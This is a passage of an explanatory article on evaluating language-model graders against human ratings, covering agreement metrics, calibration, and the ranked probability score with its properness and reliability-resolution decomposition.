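The Spearman correlation and the pair accuracy are both a perfect 1, even though the worker would use three of the summaries as they are and the grader rates none of them as usable without changes. The problem does show up in the other measures, with an exact-match accuracy of 0, a mean absolute error of 4 levels and a kappa of 0.20.

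### Thirty-three graders and 4,501 workers' ratings

Lyu and Thompson tested whether real graders have this fault. They used an existing survey in which people in the United States rated AI responses to workplace tasks from occupations in which they reported experience. The survey used the nine-point scale from the paralegal example, where 1 means someone would have to redo the response from the beginning, 7 is the lowest acceptable rating, and 9 means excellent work that needs no changes. Lyu and Thompson compared the test set's 4,501 ratings, from 901 workers, with grades from 33 configurations of seven models. The configurations differed in their prompts, their training and whether they graded responses one at a time or several together.

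All 33 configurations ordered responses to the same task better than chance. Twenty-five had a pair accuracy of at least 0.60, and the best of those that graded nearly all the responses reached 0.658. But the share of acceptable responses implied by their grades ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, with a median of 43.9%. Workers rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable (7 or higher).

| Grader | Pair accuracy | Mean bias | Share rated 7 or higher |
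|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B, one response at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B, several together, with examples | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| Word-based baseline | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |

Claude Opus and the Qwen model that graded one response at a time had almost the same pair accuracy, but their average grades were 4.4 points apart. Across the 32 configurations with nearly complete results, pair accuracy was only weakly related to bias.

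Of the 33 graders, 29 had a negative bias, meaning they graded more strictly than the workers did. One reason may be that some graders almost never gave the top grade, 9. On the full survey of 45,796 ratings, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave fewer than 0.05% of responses a 9, while workers gave 27% of the responses in the training set a 9. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that model graders rated items lower than human raters did, and it lists a tendency to avoid the top levels among the possible causes.

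The word-based baseline in the last row is a simple statistical formula that predicts a rating from the words in the response, giving more weight to words that few other responses contain. It had no access to the task or the occupation, yet it beat the median grader's pair accuracy of 0.631 and came within 0.015 of the best. It had the advantage of training on 36,649 workers' ratings, and its word counts may have partly identified which AI model wrote a response. But its success means that a pair accuracy of 0.64 is weak evidence that a grader understands the work.

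#### Why a small bias was not enough

GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest bias of the 33, at +0.12 points, but overestimated the acceptable share by 17.3 percentage points. Its grades were less spread out than the workers', and many were so close to the threshold that a small shift would move many responses across it. One of the researchers' controls gave every response the average training rating of 6.92. Its bias was only −0.05 points, but it rated no responses acceptable.

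The choice of measure therefore affects which grader a user would pick. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split the test tasks in half at random, chose a grader on one half and checked its acceptable share on the other. The average error in that share was 10.5 percentage points when they chose by pair accuracy, 17.3 when they chose by smallest bias, and 5.8 when they chose by the error in the share itself. Choosing by that error lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018.

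A grader can get better at ordering responses while its average grades become less accurate. When the fine-tuned Qwen model graded several responses together, with examples in the prompt, its pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658, but the correlation between its average grades for occupations and the workers' averages fell from 0.254 to 0.087. A grader that compares responses to the same task can give the best one a high grade even if all of them are poor, and this grader's scores did become more like a ranking within each task. The researchers repeated the comparison on other tasks and workers, and the result met criteria they had set in advance. However, the correlation clearly declined only in versions of this one fine-tuned model, and the workers' averages for occupations were unreliable.

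#### What calibration repaired

The researchers then corrected the grades with isotonic regression, which converts each grade to an expected worker rating and requires only that a higher grade never gets a lower rating. They fitted the conversion on some tasks and tested it on others. The correction reduced the bias to at most 0.003 points for every grader with nearly complete results, but the corrected grades explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings.

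For the median grader, the share of responses with corrected grades of 7 or higher still differed from the workers' share by 10.7 percentage points, down from 24.0 before correction. The correction predicts an average rating, and averages cluster near the middle. A response with an expected rating of 6.8 counts as unacceptable even if it has a good chance of getting a 7 or more.

When the researchers instead fitted the probability of a rating of 7 or higher and averaged those probabilities, the error was at most 0.1 points. A predictive distribution supplies this probability directly. But giving every response the same probability, the workers' share of such ratings in the training data, worked equally well. Like any base-rate forecast, this got the total right without any information about which responses were acceptable.

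The graders also did little to reduce the need for human ratings. Lyu and Thompson simulated a survey in which workers rate only some of the responses and a grader's scores help estimate the overall average rating or the share of responses that are acceptable. At best, adding the grader's scores reduced the estimate's standard deviation by about 4% compared with using the workers' ratings alone.

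Only one worker rated each response, so the study could not separate a worker's error from a grader's. Workers' errors lower both pair accuracy and the variance a grader can explain, so the 8.5% understates how well the graders track quality. They are a poor explanation for the biases, because random errors would largely cancel out over 4,501 ratings. Many of the 33 configurations are variants of the same Qwen model, so they are not independent. The graders' strictness does seem stable, because eight configurations had nearly the same biases on a second set of tasks rated by different workers.

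### High agreement on levels that are out of order

Even a measure that accounts for the scale's position can give a good result when the scale itself is not working. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. One question asked whether the comment called for violence against a group, with five responses ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

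They analysed the ratings with a Rasch model, a statistical model that separates the properties of the comment, the question and the rater. If *p*ₖ is the probability of response *k*, the model is

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on the question, and α is the rater's threshold for calling something hateful. τₖ is the threshold for moving up from response *k* − 1 to response *k*. The τₖ thresholds should rise with *k*, because "strongly agree" ought to require more than "agree".

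If the thresholds don't increase in order, some responses are never the most likely choice, whatever the comment. Let *x* stand for θ − δ − α, and suppose the threshold between "disagree" and "neither" is 2 and the one between "neither" and "agree" is 1. "Neither" is more likely than "disagree" only if *x* is above 2, and more likely than "agree" only if *x* is below 1. Since *x* can't be both, "neither" no longer works as a step between the other two.

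For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds had no general order, but agreement was often high as measured by quadratic weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| Question | Alpha among the models | Average kappa between a model and the median human response |
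|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Violence | 0.758 | 0.872 |
| Genocide | 0.547 | 0.791 |

All three kappas pass the usual threshold of 0.70, but raters can agree on a faulty scale if they skip the same levels. For example, if every model jumps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at about the same point, agreement will be high even though the models almost never use the three levels in between.

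Human raters had trouble with these questions too, and the researchers merged the five responses to each question into two for the human scale. The disorder is therefore partly a fault of the questionnaire. The agreement figures come from a set of 70 comments, while the thresholds come from a set of 5,990.

Rank correlation also missed a difference in thresholds. The researchers built one hatefulness scale from the human ratings and another from the models' ratings, and the two put the comments in nearly the same order (Spearman correlation 0.916). But a comment had to be much more hateful before the models agreed that it was dehumanising, violent or genocidal. For one comment about disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the models called it genocidal.

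### When a simple metric is enough

Agreement measures need only one grade per item, so they work with any model, including those that don't expose their token probabilities. They are also widely used, which makes it much easier to combine results across studies. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), for example, pooled 890 values of quadratic weighted kappa from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to the same ten questions.

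An average error can be all a developer needs to choose between grading methods. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on four sets of expert-graded responses, using mean absolute error adjusted for the length of each scale. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 0.098 with a plain rubric and 0.469 with a software-optimised prompt. With a gap that large, a developer can choose the plain rubric without analysing probabilities. On essays and biology answers, GPT-4.1 with a plain rubric did at least as well as a few non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

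Using two measures together can also help locate a problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three model graders using Krippendorff's alpha, which depends on the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order. If the graders had only used different parts of the scale, the correlation would have been much higher than alpha. The two values were nearly identical, so the graders also disagreed about the order. According to ETS, a testing organisation, common practice in essay scoring is to check kappa, compare it with the kappa between two human raters, and separately check the difference between the average machine and human scores.

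Single grades were also enough to reveal the main fault in Lyu and Thompson's study. The shares of grades at 7 or higher were 3.0% and 97.9%, both far from the 61.1% in the workers' ratings, and anyone with those ratings could have found this by counting. A user who needs only a count or an average should start by comparing it directly with the human one.

Single grades are not enough when a decision depends on an individual item's probabilities. For example, a team might send an answer to a human whenever the grader gives it at least a 10% chance of being a 2 or lower. An answer whose most likely grade is 4 can meet that condition. The team has to check the probabilities directly to find out whether such answers have low reference grades about as often as the grader predicts.

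## How does the ranked probability score work?

The ranked probability score (RPS) compares a whole predictive distribution with one reference grade. To calculate it, we take the Brier score of the cumulative probability at each cut and add up the results.

### From one question to a whole scale

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability of "yes", and *o* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1, which a forecaster gets by being certain and wrong. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

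The original formula also adds the squared gap for "no", which doubles the score. With that formula, Brier's ten example forecasts averaged 0.19, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have averaged 0.42. With the modern formula, the averages are 0.095 and 0.21.

The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the RPS in 1969 in a short journal note. According to *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014), it began in utility theory and became a major tool of forecast evaluation. If *P*ₖ is the grader's cumulative probability at cut *k*, and *O*ₖ is 1 if the reference grade is *k* or lower and 0 otherwise, then

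RPS = Σ (*P*ₖ − *O*ₖ)², summed over the *K* − 1 cuts.

Suppose the example grader's answer has a reference grade of 4.

| Cut | Cumulative probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Between 4 and 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Sum (RPS) | | | 0.1629 |

The other distribution from the start, 0.25, 0.20, 0.08, 0.45 and 0.02, also puts 0.45 on level 4. Its RPS is 0.55, because it has so much probability on levels 1 and 2.

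*Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”* (Tippett, 2008) defines the RPS as this plain sum, which runs from 0 to *K* − 1. Other papers, including *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023), divide the sum by *K* − 1 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The two versions differ by a factor of four on a five-level scale and nine on a ten-level scale, so readers need to know which one a paper uses before comparing results.

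### Two graders that other scores can't separate

Suppose an answer has a reference grade of 5, and two graders, Near and Far, both give level 5 a probability of 0.6. Near puts the remaining 0.4 on level 4, while Far puts it on level 1.

| Measure | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade | 5 (correct) | 5 (correct) |
| Log score | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Brier score over all five levels | 0.32 | 0.32 |
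| RPS | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The log score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the reference grade, so both graders score −ln 0.6 = 0.511. The Brier score sums the squared errors over all the levels. For both graders, this is (0.6 − 1)² at level 5 plus 0.4² at the level given the remaining probability, which totals 0.32 whichever level that is.

The RPS gives the two different scores because it uses cumulative probabilities. Near is off by 0.4 only at the cut between 4 and 5, so its score is 0.4² = 0.16. Far gives a 40% chance that the grade is 1, and so also a 40% chance that it is 2 or lower, 3 or lower, and 4 or lower. It is off by 0.4 at all four cuts, so its score is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64.

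This result doesn't make Near the better grader, because a single outcome can't show which of two probability forecasts is better (Wheatcroft, 2019, *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*). Raters may be divided on answers like this one, giving 60% of them a 5 and 40% a 1. Over many such answers, Far would average 0.96 and Near 1.44.

### Why the true probabilities score best

Brier wanted a verification system that gave forecasters no incentive to misstate what they expected, and proper scoring rules meet this aim. A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, with the signs reversed so that higher scores are better.

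We can prove that the RPS is strictly proper one cut at a time. If the true probability of "yes" at a cut is *q* and the grader states *p*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero if the grader states *q* and positive otherwise, so *q* is the best forecast.

Now add up the cuts. If *Q*ₖ is the true cumulative probability at cut *k*, the expected RPS is

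Σ (*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ)² + Σ *Q*ₖ(1 − *Q*ₖ).

The result holds even though the outcomes at different cuts are related (a grade of 2 or lower is also 3 or lower), because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Stating the true distribution makes the first sum zero. Any other distribution has a different cumulative probability at one or more cuts, so its expected score is worse. *Deep and interpretable regression models for ordinal outcomes* (2020) proves propriety by the same reduction to Brier scores.

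If the example grader's distribution is the true one for a group of answers, its average RPS over them will be 0.0196 + 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.1875 = 0.51. Reporting a plain "4" for all of them would give an average of 0.67.

Some natural-looking scores are not proper, such as the average probability that a grader gives to the correct grade, where higher is better. The example grader averages 0.02² + 0.08² + 0.20² + 0.45² + 0.25² = 0.31 if it states its true distribution, but 0.45 if it puts all its probability on level 4. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that it favours overstating the most likely outcomes. *Deep and interpretable regression models for ordinal outcomes* also shows that a training loss based on quadratic weighted kappa is improper.

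Propriety matters when people choose between graders, even though a language model usually has no information about how a user plans to score it. A developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best linear score will tend to keep an overconfident grader.

### Comparing distributions with single grades

The cumulative probabilities of a plain grade are all 0 or 1, so the gap at each cut is 0 or 1 in size. Squaring changes neither number, so the RPS is the number of cuts between the grade and the reference grade. For example, there are three cuts between a grade of 2 and a reference grade of 5, so the RPS is 3.

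The RPS of a plain grade is therefore its absolute error, so we can compare a mean RPS with a mean absolute error on the same items. The grader that marked answers A to F had a mean absolute error of 0.50 levels. If its distributions for those six answers had a mean RPS of 0.35, its probabilities would have improved on its grades. If the mean RPS were 0.60, the user would have done better to use the grades alone. Anyone who divides the RPS by *K* − 1 must also divide the absolute error by *K* − 1 for this comparison to work.

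When a grader has to give a single level, the median minimizes the expected absolute error. The median is the first level at which the cumulative probability reaches one half, and it can differ from the most likely level. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for levels 1 to 5, the most likely level is 1 and the median is 2. If those probabilities are right, always answering 1 gives a mean absolute error of 1.6 levels, and always answering 2 gives 1.4.

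The median also matters when the grader gives a distribution. The example grader's RPS depends on the reference grade as follows.

| Reference grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | 2.32 | 1.36 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

Moving the reference grade up from *k* to *k* + 1 changes the RPS by 2*P*ₖ − 1, where *P*ₖ is the cumulative probability the grader gives to grades up to *k*. The RPS therefore falls while *P*ₖ is below one half and rises once it exceeds one half, so it is lowest when the reference grade is the median of the grader's distribution.

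Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, use this property to turn a distribution into a set of plausible levels. They keep every level that would give an RPS below a limit if it were the true level. They choose the limit on labelled items so that the sets contain the true level as often as the user requires, for example 90% of the time. A limit of 0.70 would give the example answer the set 3, 4 and 5. Because the RPS only rises with distance from the median, these sets never have gaps.

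### The continuous version

Weather forecasters often predict an amount, such as millimetres of rain, instead of a category. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to every possible threshold *t*, so the sum becomes an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *O*(*t*))² d*t*.

*F*(*t*) is the stated probability that the amount will be *t* or less, and *O*(*t*) is 1 if the observed amount is *t* or less and 0 otherwise. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) describes the RPS as the natural discrete analogue of the CRPS and notes that both are strictly proper.

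The two scores are equal on a rubric if we treat its levels as the numbers 1 to *K*. No probability lies between whole numbers, so *F* is flat from one level to the next, and each interval of length 1 adds the squared gap at one cut. The RPS therefore counts every step between levels as the same size, even though calculating it requires only their order.

Gneiting and Raftery give another formula for the CRPS, which applies to the RPS as well:

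RPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|.

Here *y* is the reference grade, *X* and *X*′ are two grades drawn independently from the grader's distribution, and E means the average over such draws. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the reference grade. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which measures the distribution's spread.

| | Average distance from the reference grade | Half the average distance between draws | RPS |
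|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Far | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) studies the family of scores with this form, which includes the RPS and the Brier score but not the log score. For any score in this family, the score of the average of several forecast distributions equals the average of their individual scores minus a measure of how much the forecasts disagree.

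The four models graded the severity of the unauthorised production run as 2, 5, 6 and 7. These grades are on average 3 levels below the reference severity of 8. The RPS of the pooled grades is 2, because it subtracts a disagreement term of 1 from that average.

The pool can't score worse than its members do on average, but it can score worse than the best member, as it does in this example. Krüger also shows that if the members are calibrated and disagree, their averaged forecast is underconfident.

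### Earth mover's distance

Machine-learning researchers often measure errors on ordered scales with the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. If we imagine a distribution as piles of earth, it is the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. On a scale with equal steps, the distance between a grader's distribution and the reference grade is

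Σ |*P*ₖ − *O*ₖ|.

The earth mover's distance adds up the same gaps as the RPS, but without squaring them. Because all the probability has to move to the reference grade, the sum equals the average distance E|*X* − *y*|, which is 0.4 for Near and 1.6 for Far. This distance is also the first term of the RPS formula, which then subtracts a credit for spread.

Without that credit, the score is improper. If the example grader's distribution is the true one, reporting it gives an average earth mover's distance of 1.01, while putting all the probability on 4 gives 0.67. A developer who chose graders by this measure would favour those that put all their probability on the median, even when the true grade is uncertain.

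Squaring the gap at each cut before adding makes the score proper again. Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016) trained image classifiers with this squared version, which is the RPS under another name, in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*. *PHUDGE* (2024) used it to train a small language model that grades answers from 1 to 5. The name "squared earth mover's distance" is confusing because it could also mean the square of the total distance, which is a different score and is not proper.

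A related problem arises when the reference is a distribution based on a few observations, such as the grades of five raters. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, give an example in which the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The average distance from a single observation is 1/3 for the true distribution but 1/4 for a forecast of exactly 0.5, so the wrong forecast scores better. In simulations, forecasts that were too narrow kept this advantage with up to 25 observations. The sum or integral of squared gaps does not have this problem with any number of observations.

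### The case for the log score

A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Unlike the RPS, the log score is local, and Wheatcroft argues that this is a reason to prefer it. Wheatcroft is responding to Constantinou and Fenton, who helped make the RPS popular for football forecasts by arguing that a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is.

One of their examples compares two forecasts for a match that the home team won.

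| | Home win | Draw | Away win | RPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.562 |
| Second forecast | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.511 |

The RPS is slightly better for the first forecast, even though the second gave the actual result a higher probability. Constantinou and Fenton defend this ranking with the example of a gambler betting against an away win, who needs the combined probability of a home win and a draw. That probability is 0.90 in the first forecast and 0.80 in the second. Wheatcroft replies that this gambler should evaluate the yes-or-no forecast of an away win separately. We also learn little from a home win about how likely the draw or the away win was, so Wheatcroft sees no reason to reward the probability placed on either.

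Wheatcroft then tested how quickly each score can identify a perfect forecaster. The simulation took probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches, drew results from them, and compared these true probabilities with similar but wrong ones. When the two sets were very similar, the log score picked the true probabilities most often, followed by the Brier score over all three outcomes and then the RPS. When they differed more, the log score usually still did best, but the Brier score and the RPS were about equal.

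This is good evidence that the log score uses data efficiently, which matters to anyone with few reference grades. But one of the two forecasters in the simulation was always perfect, unlike any real grader. All proper scores favour a perfect forecaster on average, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Wheatcroft does not settle which imperfect forecasts a score should favour.

For a rubric, the choice of score depends on how people use the grades. A team that rejects answers graded 2 or lower and publishes those graded 4 or higher relies on the probabilities at two cuts. The RPS is the sum of separate evaluations at each cut, so the team can follow Wheatcroft's advice by reporting those terms individually. The log score can't show whether misplaced probability would have changed either decision.

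The log score penalises confident errors much more heavily. In the table below, a grader gives the reference grade a small probability and puts the rest on an adjacent level.

| Probability of the reference grade | Log score | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Infinite | 1.00 |

The RPS barely distinguishes a probability of 1% from one of 0.1%, a difference that matters to someone who investigates every item with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a score for yes-or-no outcomes is equivalent to a weighted mix of decisions, each with its own threshold for action. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

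This sensitivity is a disadvantage when the small probabilities are unreliable. If a grader's probabilities come from ten runs, any level that didn't come up gets a probability of zero, and a single reference grade at that level makes the grader's average log score infinite. If a program replaces missing token probabilities with 0.00001, the log score is always 11.5 when the reference grade is a level whose probability was missing.

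Users can also combine the two approaches by summing log scores over the cuts instead of Brier scores. The cut-by-cut proof still works because the log score is strictly proper for each yes-or-no question. Near would then score 0.51 and Far 2.04, so the score would reflect distance while also penalising confident errors heavily. For most graders, it makes sense to report the mean RPS as the main result and use a log score to check small probabilities, if they come from a source that can measure them.

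### Equal cuts

The RPS gives every cut the same weight. On the quality rubric, it penalises mistaking a 5 for a 4 as much as mistaking a 3 for a 2, although the second error may matter more. Multiplying each cut's squared gap by a fixed positive weight keeps the score strictly proper, and the most obvious use for such weights is on a scale of harm. Any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a judgement about how much each boundary matters.

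### Galdran's objections and the squared variant

Galdran recommends the RPS for grading medical images, where it was little known, but raises two objections. The first is that the penalty grows only in proportion to distance. If a forecast puts all its probability on one level, the penalty for being wrong by two levels is twice the penalty for being wrong by one. Many people who grade disease want it to be four times as large, as in quadratic weighted kappa.

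The second objection is that the RPS prefers symmetric forecasts. Suppose the reference grade is 2 on a three-level scale.

| Forecast | Gaps at the two cuts | RPS | Galdran's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.36 |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.25 |

The RPS is better for the first forecast, although the second gives the correct level more probability. Galdran proposes adding the absolute gaps first and squaring the total, which reverses the ranking. Without its scaling factor, the variant is

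(Σ |*P*ₖ − *O*ₖ|)².

This is the square of the earth mover's distance. A small example shows that it isn't a proper scoring rule, although Galdran counts it as one in the comparison. Suppose the true probabilities of three levels are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Reference grade | How often it occurs | Score for stating the true distribution | Score for putting everything on level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | (0.6 + 0.4)² = 1 | 1 |
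| 2 | 20% | (0.4 + 0.4)² = 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | (0.4 + 0.6)² = 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.928 | 0.800 |

Under the variant, a grader gets a better average by claiming to be certain of the least likely level than by reporting the true distribution. The RPS gives the true distribution the better average, 0.48 against 0.80 for the false certainty. The variant also fails on the example grader's distribution, where reporting the true distribution averages 1.21 and answering only "4" averages a better 0.95.

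Galdran tested the scores on heart images with three levels of disease and retinal images with five. For each score, the test discarded the predictions with the worst values and measured how fast the quadratic weighted kappa of the rest improved. The variant did best on both sets, slightly ahead of the RPS and well ahead of the Brier and log scores. The variant is therefore good at finding predictions with large errors. But kappa squares errors too, and it uses only the most likely level of each prediction, so the test could not show whether the variant rewards false certainty.

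The preference for symmetry is less troubling than it looks because it applies to a single outcome and disappears when scores are averaged over many. It arises because squaring penalizes one large gap more than two moderate ones, but squaring also makes the RPS proper. If the second forecast in Galdran's example is the true distribution, stating it gives an average score of 0.295, which is better than the 0.380 from stating the symmetric one.

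The objection that a linear penalty is too lenient on large errors is reasonable, and a proper score can meet it. Gneiting and Raftery show that the formula E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′| remains strictly proper if we raise both distances to the same power, above 0 and below 2. With a power of 1.5, a forecast that puts all its probability on one level gets a penalty of 1 if it is wrong by one level, 2.8 if it is wrong by two and 8 if it is wrong by four. At a power of exactly 2, the score becomes the squared gap between the distribution's mean and the reference grade. It is then proper but not strictly proper, because any distribution with the right mean scores equally well.

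## How are reliability and resolution told apart?

A mean RPS can show that one grader did worse than another, but not why. Its probabilities may be too extreme, or it may be unable to tell good items from bad ones. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated these faults by splitting the score into three parts:

score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability penalizes stated probabilities that differ from observed frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution credits a grader for sorting items into groups with different outcomes. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of reference grades, so it is the same for every grader tested on the same items. Some papers call reliability "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination".

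### The split at one cut

Suppose a grader called Bold grades 100 items on a three-level scale and uses only two distributions.

| Bold's forecast (low, medium, high) | Items | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 60 | 42 | 12 | 6 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 40 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| All items | 100 | 46 | 24 | 30 |

At the cut between low and medium, the grader predicts whether the reference grade is low. Bold gave 60 items a 90% chance of being low, and 70% of them were. It gave the other 40 a 0% chance, and 10% of them were low.

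If a group of items has the stated probability *p* and the observed frequency *o*, its average Brier score is

*o*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *o*)*p*² = (*p* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

This is the formula from the proof that the RPS is proper, with an observed frequency in place of the true probability. For the 60 items it gives 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, and for the 40 items 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Weighting the groups by size gives a mean Brier score of 0.19.

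The squared gaps (*p* − *o*)² are the part caused by wrong probabilities. Their weighted average is the reliability, 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.028.

The remaining part, *o*(1 − *o*), is the variance of the outcomes within a group, and its weighted average is 0.162. Let *b* be the frequency of "yes" among all the items, here 0.46. The variance of all the outcomes is *b*(1 − *b*), and it equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' frequencies. The average variance within the groups is therefore *b*(1 − *b*) minus the weighted average of (*o* − *b*)². If *w* is a group's share of the items, the whole identity is

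mean Brier score = Σ *w*(*p* − *o*)² − Σ *w*(*o* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Here the reliability is 0.028, the resolution is 0.6 × 0.24² + 0.4 × 0.36² = 0.0864, and the uncertainty is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.2484, so the score is 0.028 − 0.0864 + 0.2484 = 0.19, as before.

### Adding up the cuts

The RPS is a sum of Brier scores, so we can split each cut separately and add up the parts.

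| | Low/medium cut | Medium/high cut | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0280 | 0.0420 | 0.0700 |
| Resolution | 0.0864 | 0.0600 | 0.1464 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2484 | 0.2100 | 0.4584 |
| Score | 0.1900 | 0.1920 | 0.3820 |

Suppose a grader called Modest sorts the items into the same two groups but gives each group's observed grade frequencies as its probabilities, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the 60 items and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the 40. Its most likely grades are the same as Bold's, so both graders are right on 66 of the 100 items. But Modest's reliability is 0, so its RPS is 0.312, lower than Bold's 0.382.

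A skill score makes such numbers easier to read. It compares the grader with a reference forecast, usually the base-rate forecast:

skill = 1 − (grader's RPS) / (reference forecast's RPS).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the reference forecast has a skill of 0, and a forecast worse than the reference has a negative skill, as Leutbecher (2024) explains in *Ensemble Verification I*, a training course for weather forecasters. The base-rate forecast's RPS equals the uncertainty, so skill relative to it also equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

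| Grader | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | RPS | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 66% | 0 | 0.1464 | 0.312 | 31.9% |
| Bold | 66% | 0.070 | 0.1464 | 0.382 | 16.7% |
| Bold's most likely grades alone | 66% | 0.128 | 0.1464 | 0.440 | 4.0% |
| Base-rate forecast | 46% | 0 | 0 | 0.458 | 0% |

Bold loses almost half of its potential skill to overconfidence. Its plain grades do even worse because they amount to complete certainty, and they barely beat a forecast made without looking at the items.

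A calibrated grader with a resolution of only 0.0764 would have an RPS of 0.382, the same as Bold. The two graders would need different remedies, because a correction fitted afterwards would help only Bold.

### The parts as differences between scores

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shortcut that needs only the scores of the grader, a recalibrated version of it and the base-rate forecast. The recalibrated version replaces each probability the grader states with how often the outcome occurred when the grader stated it. Modest is the recalibrated version of Bold.

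- Reliability is the grader's score minus the recalibrated score: 0.382 − 0.312 = 0.070.
- Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score: 0.4584 − 0.312 = 0.1464.
- Uncertainty is the base-rate score: 0.4584.

The same subtraction works for any score, including the log score. Bröcker had already shown in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score splits into three such parts, none of them negative. Siegert notes that the Brier score is special because its differences can be written as squared distances, which can be shown in a diagram. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) rewrite the split for predictions of an average so that neither term contains the outcomes. Miscalibration becomes the distance between the predictions and their calibrated version, and discrimination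 becomes a distance from a constant prediction.

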